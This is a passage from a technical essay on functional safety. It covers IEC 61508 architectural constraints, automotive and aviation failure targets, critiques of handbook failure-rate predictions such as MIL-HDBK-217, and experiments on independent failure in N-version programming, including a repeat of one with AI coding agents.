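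A designer who uses redundancy again has to allow for shared causes of failure. In IEC's example, a function with a SIL 2 target uses two sensors, a three-channel controller and one contactor, which is an electrically operated power switch. Their failure rates of 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which just misses SIL 2. One suggested remedy is to change the type and mounting of the sensors, which cuts their β from 10% to 5% and lowers the total to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, enough to meet the target. The other is to add a second contactor, which lowers the total to 6.3 × 10⁻⁷.

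### Limits that override the calculation

Even a function with a good enough PFD may not qualify for its SIL. IEC 61508 also sets architectural constraints, which cap the level according to how the hardware is arranged. They depend on three properties of each subsystem:

- Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that the subsystem can have and still work. It is 0 for one valve and 1 for a pair of which either can act.
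- The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected.
- A subsystem is type A if its failure modes and its behaviour under fault are fully known and good field data supports its failure rates. Otherwise it is type B.

IEC (1999), the final draft of the first edition's hardware part, gives these maximum levels:

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 | Type A, tolerance 1 | Type A, tolerance 2 | Type B, tolerance 0 | Type B, tolerance 1 | Type B, tolerance 2 |
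|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The pressure sensor in the 61508 Association's example has 500 FIT of safe failures, 800 FIT of dangerous detected failures and 500 FIT of dangerous undetected failures. With a yearly test, a single sensor has a PFD of 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range. But its safe failure fraction is 72%, and sensors with built-in electronics are often type B, so the architectural constraints table in IEC 61508 limits it to SIL 1. A designer who needs SIL 2 must fit a second sensor.

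The standard's architectural constraints can overrule the calculation it requires. IEC's stated reason is to make the architecture robust enough for the complexity of the subsystem. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Architectural Constraints*, say the rules prevent designers from using over-optimistic failure figures to justify hardware that is too simple. The figures may be over-optimistic because the input data is uncertain or because an analyst has overlooked a way the part can fail. Redundancy also helps against some failures that the calculation omits. IEC (2003), in its guidance for the process industries, notes that redundancy protects against many systematic hardware faults, since these do not necessarily appear in both channels at the same time.

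The safe failure fraction is a questionable way to achieve this. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a manufacturer can raise it by making the product fail safe more often. If the pressure sensor had eight times as many safe failures, its fraction would rise to about 91% and its cap to SIL 2, with no reduction in dangerous failures. The 2010 edition tightened the definition of safe failures to include only those that push the system towards a safe state, according to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*. This excludes failures with no effect, but spurious trips still count.

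The 2010 edition also introduced an alternative, Route 2H, which drops the safe failure fraction for designers with enough field data. According to PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), they must have more than 90% confidence that the function meets its target. Even with good data, Route 2H still requires redundancy at the highest levels, with a fault tolerance of 1 at SIL 3 and 2 at SIL 4.

### Cars and aircraft

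ISO 26262 grades the safety requirements of road vehicles by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. It has three hardware metrics. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is an hourly rate, similar to the PFH. The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related failure rate that cannot cause a hazard directly, either because the fault is harmless or because some other mechanism covers it. The latent fault metric concerns faults that do nothing on their own but could disable the protection against a second fault, such as a dead monitoring circuit. It measures how much of the remaining failure rate is not hidden in this way. The hardware part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has these target values, some of which are only recommendations at the lower levels:

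| Level | PMHF | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT) | At least 99% | At least 90% |
| ASIL C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| ASIL B | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| ASIL A | None | None | None |

For example, if a steering controller has 1,000 FIT of safety-related hardware and an ASIL D requirement, at most 10 FIT (1%) may lead directly to a hazard, and at most 99 of the other 990 FIT (10%) may be latent. These percentage limits have much the same purpose as IEC's constraints. A manufacturer cannot meet them just by finding a handbook with lower failure rates, because halving every rate leaves the percentages unchanged.

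In civil aviation, the best-known target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition of a large aeroplane, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of those on board. The regulators' guidance derives this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators assumed, without counting, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic conditions, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

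No test programme could observe such a rate directly, since 10⁹ hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant channels, so shared causes matter even more than they do in a chemical plant. If two independent channels each fail 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and the crew checks both before every one-hour flight, the probability that both fail during a flight is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of their failures have a shared cause, that probability rises to 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 300 times the target. Aviation also sets its own limit on relying on these calculations by requiring that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

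### What the sum leaves out

None of these calculations includes systematic failures, apart from the hardware mistakes that β partly covers. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, confirms that both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 exclude systematic failures from the hardware metrics.

The omitted risk can be larger than the calculated sum. Suppose that one in 500 such plants has an undiscovered mistake, such as the limit mistyped as 100 bar, that makes the shutdown fail on every demand. The shutdown at a randomly chosen plant then has a 0.002 probability of failing on demand from that cause alone, which uses up the whole target and leaves no allowance for parts wearing out.

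Norway's petroleum industry often uses a method called PDS, which can add a contribution from systematic failures to the hardware result. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, the PDS handbook argues that random hardware failures are only a limited fraction of the failures plants experience, so a prediction that leaves out the rest will be too optimistic.

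## Where hardware failure rates come from and how accurate they are

The PFD calculation for the pressure shutdown used a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the feed valve, and its result can be no more accurate than that rate. IEC 61508 assumes that engineers can quantify the rate of random hardware failures "with reasonable accuracy". Engineers have compared predicted rates with test and field results since the early 1960s, and the two often differ by more than the width of a SIL band.

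### The bathtub curve

The bathtub curve shows the failure rate at each age, meaning the share of surviving parts that will fail in the next hour. Most handbooks give only the rate for the flat part of the curve, between early failures and wear-out.

If a disk drive model has a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 1,000,000 hours, about nine of every 1,000 drives should fail each year during the flat part of the failure-rate curve. People easily mistake this figure for a lifetime, but a drive will not run for 114 years, because the MTTF no longer applies once drives start to wear out.

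Burn-in and timely replacement keep equipment within the flat part of the failure-rate curve. If the manufacturer skips burn-in, the true rate is higher than the handbook's for the first months. If the plant keeps parts for too long, the true rate rises above the handbook's and stays there, which is worse for a safety system. At a site with valves of many different ages, failures may still occur steadily, so the rate in the maintenance log can look constant. But the oldest valves are the most likely to stick, and newer valves on other vessels don't protect a vessel whose own valve is old.

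Engineers disagree about whether electronics ever reach a constant failure rate. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, trace the assumption to the exponential distribution, which actuaries were using to model mortality in the early 1950s. Reliability engineers adopted it because it simplified their calculations. Tests in the early 1960s showed the failure rates of electronic systems still falling, but supporters of the constant rate called the results anomalies. In 1971 Peck published semiconductor tests in which the rate fell for many thousands of hours. Bellcore, in telecommunications, later extended the early-failure period in its method to 10,000 hours, and SAE, in the car industry, extended its own to 100,000 hours. Since 100,000 hours is over eleven years of continuous operation, many products would never reach a constant rate.

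Disk drives do not fit the constant-rate model well either. If drives failed independently at a constant rate, the times between replacements would be uncorrelated and follow an exponential distribution. Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk Failures in the Real World*, found that neither was true at large computing sites.

At the other end of the curve, chips may wear out sooner as their features shrink. Bechtold, Kilgore and colleagues (2016) project this in *Integrated Reliability*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, by extrapolating from a 2005 industry roadmap. If they are right, designers will have to plan replacement dates for chips as they do for valve seals.

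### One chip in a military handbook

The best-known source of failure rates for electronics is MIL-HDBK-217, which the US military has used since the 1960s. Its authors fitted formulas to field and test data. A typical formula takes a base failure rate for the type of part and multiplies it by factors for temperature, quality and environment. The formula for a microchip has separate terms for the silicon and the package:

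λ = (C₁ × π_T + C₂ × π_E) × π_Q × π_L

The Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), which is revision F of the handbook, works through a timing chip in the crew-accessible part of a cargo aircraft:

| Input | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C₁, silicon | 0.020 | 1,000 transistors, which count as 250 logic gates |
| π_T, temperature | 0.29 | About 50 °C inside the chip |
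| C₂, package | 0.011 | Ceramic package with 24 pins |
| π_E, environment | 4.0 | Inhabited cargo aircraft |
| π_Q, quality | 3.1 | The manufacturer's screening tests |
| π_L, learning | 1.0 | Several years in production |

λ = (0.020 × 0.29 + 0.011 × 4.0) × 3.1 × 1.0 ≈ 0.15 failures per million hours, or 150 FIT

Nearly 90% of this comes from the package term. The quality factor can also change the result fortyfold. Here the manufacturer earns 50 points for one group of tests and 30 for burn-in, and the handbook converts the total of 80 into a quality factor of 2 + 87/80 = 3.1. The factor is 10 for a chip with unknown screening and 0.25 for the highest military grade, so the same calculation would give about 500 FIT for the first and 12 FIT for the second.

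Peter and colleagues object that nobody has explained scientifically why the factors have these values or why they should be multiplied together. The environment factor represents a broad setting, such as fixed equipment on the ground, rather than a measured level of vibration or humidity. The formulas can also be badly wrong when applied beyond the data they were based on. When engineers extended an early memory-chip formula from 4K to 64K chips, it predicted a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 13 seconds.

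In the 1991 edition, the Department of Defense warns against taking a prediction as the reliability that users will measure in the field. It adds that people who treat the prediction only as a target to meet can usually find a way to meet it without changing the equipment.

### Other handbooks and field databases

Other industries have developed their own methods, many of them from MIL-HDBK-217:

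| Source | Origin | How it produces a rate |
|---|---|---|
| SN 29500 | Siemens | Base rate under reference conditions, multiplied by factors for electrical stress and temperature |
| IEC 61709 | IEC | Reference conditions, with formulas for converting rates to other conditions |
| Telcordia SR-332 | US telecommunications | Base rate multiplied by quality, stress and temperature factors, which users can combine with their own test and field data |
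| FIDES | French aerospace and defence companies | Models of the stresses over a product's life, adjusted by an audit of the company |
| OREDA | Oil and gas operators | Failures in maintenance records, divided by time in service |

Peter and colleagues listed SN 29500 as cancelled in 2015, but engineers still use it. Relyence added it to its reliability software in September 2025 to help customers meet European reporting requirements (Relyence, 2025).

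Telcordia is more flexible than MIL-HDBK-217 because its users can correct a prediction as their own data comes in. Of the five methods that Peter and colleagues compare, only FIDES identifies failure mechanisms. It also covers failures linked to development, production and maintenance, many of which IEC 61508 would class as systematic. A FIDES rate and an SN 29500 rate for the same part therefore do not cover quite the same failures, so a designer who mixes them in one PFD calculation is adding unlike quantities.

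These handbooks mostly cover electronics. For valves and other mechanical parts, engineers rely more on field databases, because a single plant rarely has enough failures of its own. A site with 25 valves like the feed valve averages about 0.44 failures a year. An analyst needs about ten failures to know the rate to within a factor of two with 90% confidence, which would take this site 23 years. OREDA pools records from many installations to get enough failures sooner, but its averages mix equipment from clean and dirty service, with good and bad maintenance. NPRD-2016, a database of non-electronic parts that Quanterion sells, draws on an even wider range of ground, airborne and naval equipment.

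### Predictions against field results

Peter and colleagues compiled many of the published comparisons between handbook predictions and measured results. The following table shows three of them, restated as failure rates, along with Schroeder and Gibson's comparison of disk drives with their datasheets.

| Equipment | Sample | Measured failure rate compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial and aircraft electronics | 14 products | From 12 times lower to 1.9 times higher |
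| US Army radios, tested in 1987 | Radios from 9 vendors | From 3 times lower to 39 times higher |
| US defence systems, surveyed by 2013 | Systems from several agencies | From 1.2 to 218 times higher |
| Disk drives at large computing sites | About 100,000 drives | Commonly 2 to 5 times higher, at most about 15 times |

In the first group, twelve of the fourteen products were more reliable than predicted, typically by a factor of four. (The critique's text gives the gap for office workstations and servers as three orders of magnitude, but the ratios in its table are 11.8 and 7.5.) Peter and colleagues chose these cases to discredit the handbooks, so the cases are not a fair sample of all predictions. Choosing them this way would tend to exaggerate the errors, yet eleven of the fourteen predictions were within a factor of ten.

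The military results are worse, and the errors are mostly in the unsafe direction. The nine radio vendors predicted MTBFs between 811 and 3,080 hours, a range of less than four to one, but the measured values ran from 51 to 6,903 hours, a range of 135 to one. Two vendors both predicted 2,000 hours, and their radios achieved 624 and 51 hours. The predictions also did not rank the radios reliably, since the rank correlation between predicted and measured values is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with only nine radios. In the survey of defence systems, Jais and colleagues at the US Army's analysis agency also found that the predictions were not a valid basis for comparing systems.

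Some of the gap arises because handbook predictions cover only failures of parts, while field tests count every system failure. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of electronic systems, in which parts caused 22% and 16% of failures. Design, manufacturing, software and other causes accounted for much of the rest. With those proportions, even a perfect prediction of part failures would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about five or six. This could explain a typical military result, but not a factor of 39 or 218.

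The disk study is useful because Schroeder and Gibson worked at Carnegie Mellon University and sold neither drives nor handbooks. The manufacturers' datasheets implied that at most 0.88% of drives would fail each year, but the study found annual replacement rates of 2% to 4% at many sites and 13% on the worst systems. However, people sometimes replace drives that still work. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) quotes an estimate that 30% to 70% of the electronic components blamed for a problem pass when retested. If 70% of the replaced drives were sound, the common range would fall to between 0.6% and 1.2%, close to the datasheet figure. The 13% would fall to about 4%, still more than four times the datasheet maximum.

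### Physics of failure and the handbook's survival

Peter and colleagues want engineers to abandon handbook rates in favour of "physics of failure". In this method, an engineer first identifies how and where a part could fail. For example, a solder joint could crack after repeated heating and cooling. The engineer then chooses a model of that mechanism, measures how much the materials and dimensions vary, and calculates how the chance of failure grows with time. If the part is likely to fail too soon, the engineer can use the model to find what to change. MIL-HDBK-217 cannot be used this way for the solder joint, because its temperature factor depends on steady temperature and not on cycles of heating and cooling.

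The method is better suited to design than to calculating PFD. It requires detailed knowledge of the materials and the conditions of use, and Peter and colleagues concede that it is hard to combine many mechanisms into one result for a complex system with this method. They work at a University of Maryland centre that develops physics-of-failure methods, so they have a stake in the argument.

The National Research Council largely adopted their view. It found that MIL-HDBK-217 wrongly assumes constant failure rates, ignores the causes of failure, omits system-level problems such as manufacturing and interfaces, handles environments crudely and cannot cover the newest parts. The panel was most disturbed that the handbook had been poor at ranking proposed defence systems. It wanted to exclude every version from further use and recommended that military developers use physics of failure instead.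 The panel's support adds authority to the critique but little new evidence, because the panel relied on the critique and published it as an appendix.

The US military has nevertheless kept the handbook. The last technical update, in February 1995, carried a cover notice that it was for guidance only and should not be cited as a requirement. A working group finished a new revision in May 2010, but according to Bechtold and colleagues the Pentagon's standards office put it on hold. In June 2022 the military issued a one-page notice validating the 1995 text, which remains the current version. Engineers still use it too. VITA Technologies, a trade magazine for embedded computing, reported a survey of 1,900 off-the-shelf electronic items, of which 437 had published and traceable predictions. MIL-HDBK-217 was the source for 167 (38%) of those.

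Handbook methods persist partly out of habit and partly because the alternatives take more work. Some companies also have a commercial interest in their continued use. Software vendors sell tools that automate them, and Quanterion markets its successor to MIL-HDBK-217, called 217Plus, as a replacement for the handbook that the Department of Defense stopped updating.

### Certificates and maintenance records

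The designer of the pressure shutdown would probably take the valve's failure rate from its SIL certificate. Thomas claims in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* that certificate rates are frequently ten times lower than rates in users' field data, such as OREDA and the US nuclear regulator's reports. Thomas attributes the difference to certificate rates excluding failures that certifiers class as systematic, such as fouling and operator error.

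If exclusion were the only reason for a tenfold gap, nine in ten field failures would have to fall into the excluded categories. That is possible for a valve in dirty service but seems high for one on clean gas. Thomas gives no side-by-side figures for the same valve model. The disk study suggests that manufacturers' figures can be too low, but it is limited evidence about valves because disk drives do not clog with process fluid.

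Everyone involved has a reason to prefer certain numbers. Manufacturers sell more valves if their failure rates are low, and the certifiers work for the manufacturers. exida argues for counting every failure but also sells certificates and failure-rate data. Thomas sits on an advisory board for exida's programme for certifying engineers. Plant operators also have a reason to prefer low rates, because a higher rate could oblige them to test more often or buy a second valve.

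Manufacturers have a fair argument for excluding some failures from their rates. They cannot control whether a customer installs a valve in the wrong service, and counting such mistakes would make a good product look unreliable. The exclusion becomes misleading when the designer enters the certificate rate in the PFD formula as if it covered everything that could stop the valve from closing. If fouling or freezing can occur at the plant and the designer makes no allowance for them, the calculated PFD will be too low.

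### Are rough numbers good enough?

Defenders of these calculations often accept that the failure rates are rough but argue that they are good enough to improve a design. When the American standard for safety systems appeared in 1996, several people said that no one had good failure-rate data. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook, replies that even approximate data exposed "weak link" designs. Engineers had been connecting an expensive SIL 3 controller to an ordinary switch and solenoid and assuming that the whole function was SIL 3, but the calculation showed that the function might not even reach SIL 1.

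This defence holds when the differences are large. In the 61508 Association's example, the valve assembly's undetected failure rate was over 400 times the processor's. Even if both figures were wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, the valve assembly's rate would still be higher. The radio results suggest that the defence is much less convincing for two competing valves whose certified failure rates differ by a factor of two.

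It also does not justify the SIL that a designer claims at the end of the calculation. Each band covers a factor of ten. For a single valve, the PFD is proportional to the failure rate, so an error in one carries straight over to the other. If the calculated PFD is equally likely to fall anywhere in the band on a logarithmic scale, the chance that an error by a factor of k moves it into another band is log₁₀ k:

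| Error in the failure rate | Chance of a wrong SIL |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 30% |
| Factor of 4 | 60% |
| Factor of 10 or more | 100% |

The typical error was a factor of about four for the fourteen electronic products and three for the radios. Errors of that size would put the function in the wrong band at least about half the time. Most of the electronic products would have turned out safer than claimed and most of the radios less safe, and a designer cannot tell in advance which will happen. These records cover electronics, not shutdown valves, but they give no reason to think that a designer can reliably tell a SIL 2 function from a SIL 3 one from handbook rates alone. "Reasonable accuracy" is a fair description only if it means within about one order of magnitude.

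Plant operators can at least catch the worst errors after installation. If the true rate at the site with 25 valves were ten times higher than the assumed rate, the maintenance team would find four or five stuck valves in the first year's tests. If the assumed rate were right, the chance of finding four or more in one year would be about one in a thousand, so the team would have good reason to reject that rate. A rate that is wrong by a factor of two, however, could go unnoticed for decades.

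## Why software gets development rules and no failure rate

In the 61508 Association's example, the controller contributed less than 0.2% of the PFD, partly because the calculation left out its software. IEC 61508 grades software by systematic capability (SC), from SC 1 to SC 4. According to Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a controller program needs at least SC 3 for a SIL 3 function. Developers can claim a higher SC if they have used more of the techniques the standard lists.

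Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets out these techniques in tables, one for each stage of development. These are the entries for verifying code in the first edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof that the program meets its specification | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing, with inputs drawn as they would arise in use | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
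| Static analysis, which examines the code without running it | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing, which run the code | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Measures of the program's complexity | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Developers must justify leaving out any highly recommended technique. The programmer of the controller for the SIL 2 pressure shutdown would therefore be expected to analyse and test the code, but could skip the formal proof.

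Assessors also look at how thoroughly developers applied each technique. CASS (2023), a British scheme for assessing conformity with IEC 61508, publishes a template for this. At every SIL, assessors check that each software requirement is unambiguous and traces back to a requirement on the whole system. At SIL 3 they also expect a precise notation and a check that the requirements cover every state of the system. At SIL 4 they expect a formal method. The template also requires the software to guard its operating parameters against out-of-range values, which applies to the mistyped limit of 100 bar.

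DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists objectives instead of techniques. There are 71 at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. Someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the objectives at level A and 18 at level B. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

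RTCA, the American body that publishes DO-178C, warns that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote this warning with approval in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. People still attach rates to the levels; *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), for example, matches the levels of several standards, including DO-178C, to failures per hour. Aviation does have such rates, but they apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, not to the software. The rate for a catastrophic failure condition, for example, is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

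### Five reasons for leaving out the rate

Software does not wear out, so a controller program that has run for ten years is identical to a copy installed yesterday. Hardware failure rates reflect corrosion, fatigue and variations in manufacture, and Daniels and Tudor point out that programs have none of these. This rules out a failure rate based on ageing, but a program can still have a failure rate. The shutdown with the mistyped limit fails every time the pressure passes 10 bar, so its failure rate depends on how often that happens.

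Repair also affects hardware and software differently. Replacing a burnt-out transistor restores the old failure rate, because the new transistor can burn out too. When a programmer corrects the limit to 10 bar, that failure is gone for good, and the record of past failures describes an earlier version of the program. The corrected program may still be unreliable. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each defect fixed. Neither has a known defect at the end, but anyone would expect more failures from the second.

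Engineers predict a circuit board's failure rate by adding up the rates of its parts, but no handbook gives a rate for a line of code, because the same line may be correct in one program and disastrous in another. Averages don't help much either, because defects cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defect. Researchers have proposed formulas that predict reliability from a program's structure or from the rate at which testers find defects, but RTCA declined to give guidance on them because it had no confidence in their results.

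Very low failure rates also cannot be measured before the software enters service, because the test would have to run for far longer than any project lasts. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, makes this argument for the most critical software. The argument is much weaker for a function that is allowed to fail twice in a thousand demands.

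Finally, copies of a program share all its faults. A second valve cut the vessel's PFD by a factor of 17, but a second controller with the same program would give no protection against the mistyped limit. The obvious remedy is to have different people write each controller's program.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the system runs all the versions at once, and a voter takes the majority output. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two programs and disconnect if the programs disagree. If three versions each fail once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same demand about three times in a million.

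In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, 3,000 miles apart, write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

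Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about a hundred standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

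Some of the students had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle between them and see whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of those same inputs. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

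Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and his former students. They called the student programmers' development process casual, the tests too few and the program too small. In their own experiment, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

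Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the students had already done their own testing. In an earlier UCLA experiment, the average version had failed on 27% of inputs, though those inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines and the largest program they could compare directly, UCLA's Pascal version, had 1,288, both tiny by industrial standards.

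Their best answer on the identical faults is that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether versions fail on the same input, which UCLA had not reported. Quite different faults can cause such shared failures, and identical ones may cause few. Four students wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but that mistake made versions fail together on only eight inputs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also found that they did not fail independently.

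The critics never showed that better development would remove the shared failures. They were right that results from one small geometry problem are weak evidence about other software, but Knight and Leveson had acknowledged this in their original paper.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, produced 48 acceptable programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The result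 makes it hard to blame the 1986 findings on inexperienced students, but the experiment used the same geometry problem, and the models probably learned from much of the same material.

### Is voting still worth the money?

Voting can help even when versions do not fail independently. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that a company should compare three ordinary versions with the single better version the same money could buy. Hatton estimated from Knight and Leveson's data that the three versions would fail five to nine times less often.

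Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked this in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). Averaged over all possible trios of the 27 programs, voting cut the failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.000037, a factor of 19. Independent failures would have given a factor of over 600. Hatton's argument also depends on voting remaining useful as the individual versions improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one by one, the gain fell to 7 and then rose to 59 with ten removed. The NASA data showed the opposite trend, with voting gaining a factor of only 2 to 5 under the conditions in which single programs were most reliable and 12 to 64 where they were least reliable. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which trend will apply.

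Voting helped the AI-written programs even less, cutting their average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, a factor of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times on its own, but no trio failed more than 419 times. Voting could not help when two of the three programs shared the mistake about the circle.

The argument from copies holds completely for identical programs but only partly for different ones. A designer who commissions three versions will probably get a safer system but cannot calculate how much safer. For valves, the β-factor model is at least an attempt at that calculation.

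### The missing link between method and rate

The five reasons explain why IEC does not ask for a software failure rate, but they do not show that the listed techniques are enough to meet the target. Bishop argued in 2005 that there is no technical basis for linking the techniques listed for a SIL to the SIL's implied failure rate. Any such link could hold only on average, yet developers treat compliance as proof that their own software falls within the SIL's failure-rate band.

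The same development methods are unlikely to give programs of very different sizes the same failure rate. Bishop takes three faults per thousand lines as typical of good commercial practice. At that rate, the same methods would leave three faults in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, but both would earn the same grade.

Bishop also gives figures from a real project that followed a SIL 1 process. The program had 200,000 lines, and its developers found 800 faults, of which 25 were dangerous. Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at release and calculated that, at worst, the program would fail dangerously every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours with no dangerous failure. That was better than the worst case, but the run was far too short to show that the equipment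 met SIL 1. The system was acceptable only because other safeguards limited the harm from a failure. In this one project, the developers could not have known from their compliance that the software met its target, although a worst-case estimate does not prove that it fell short.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that developers ought to know how often their software fails. A safety function that depends on software can't be more reliable than that software, so a reliability target for the function implies one for the software, even if nobody writes it down. If the sensor, controller hardware and valves of the pressure shutdown have a combined PFD of 0.0013 and the target for the whole function is 0.002, the software can contribute at most 0.0007, or about one failure in 1,400 demands. IEC does not require anyone to demonstrate that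 the software meets this limit. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has done so to an assessor's satisfaction, and they think it should be routine.

The inheritance argument is hard to fault if one accepts that software can have a probability of failure. But it shows only that a requirement exists, not how a developer can demonstrate that the software meets it. For the strictest levels, there may be no way to demonstrate this.

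### What the standards have in their favour

The standards' defenders can reply that an unreliable number would be worse than none. If designers could enter a figure for software in the PFD calculation, they could use an optimistic guess to justify a cheaper valve or less frequent tests. Under the present scheme, they have to both meet the hardware target and follow the development rules, and cannot use one to make up for falling short on the other.

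The methods are also sensible. Ladkin would trust a program more if its developers had used verified compilers and SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical proof, than if they had sent the specification to an unknown contractor and accepted whatever came back. Ladkin calls IEC's scheme "check-boxy" because it records whether developers used formal methods but not how or why. CASS assessors ask for a justification of each choice and evidence of rigour, so the complaint applies more to careless assessments than to the scheme as CASS presents it.

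The best evidence comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service by then. Daniels and Tudor both work for companies in safety-critical software, one of which sells verification tools, but a loss of that kind would be hard to hide.

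However, the record excludes software that correctly implemented bad requirements. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because its software, as specified, delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main wheels carried weight. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also met its requirements. Under IEC's definitions, these are systematic failures too. The aviation record is therefore good evidence that the rules produce correct code, but much weaker evidence that they produce safe specifications. It also cannot show which of the 71 objectives are effective.

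### Required SIL and achieved capability

Bishop wanted a separate term for the grade of the software so that nobody would confuse it with the SIL of the safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has such a term, systematic capability (SC). In Part 1 of the third edition, IEC distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the SC a developer achieves. For example, a controller program with SC 3 does not make the vessel's SIL 2 shutdown a SIL 3 function, because the sensor and valves still have their own failure rates.

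IEC's 2025 draft of the new Part 3 does not supply the link that Bishop found missing. It keeps the technique tables in a mandatory annex and describes in another annex the properties that give software its systematic capability (SC). For a requirements specification, these include completeness, correctness and freedom from ambiguity. Developers can argue that their techniques produced the right properties and that those properties justify SC 2, but this argument does not give them a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

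## Whether software that always repeats its errors can fail at random

IEC does not ask developers for a software failure rate, and some engineers believe software cannot have one. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that software failures are systematic and not random, so measuring them as random failures is technically infeasible. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, has argued since 1973 that a program can fail at random even if it makes the same error every time it gets the same input.

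### From fixed errors to a random process

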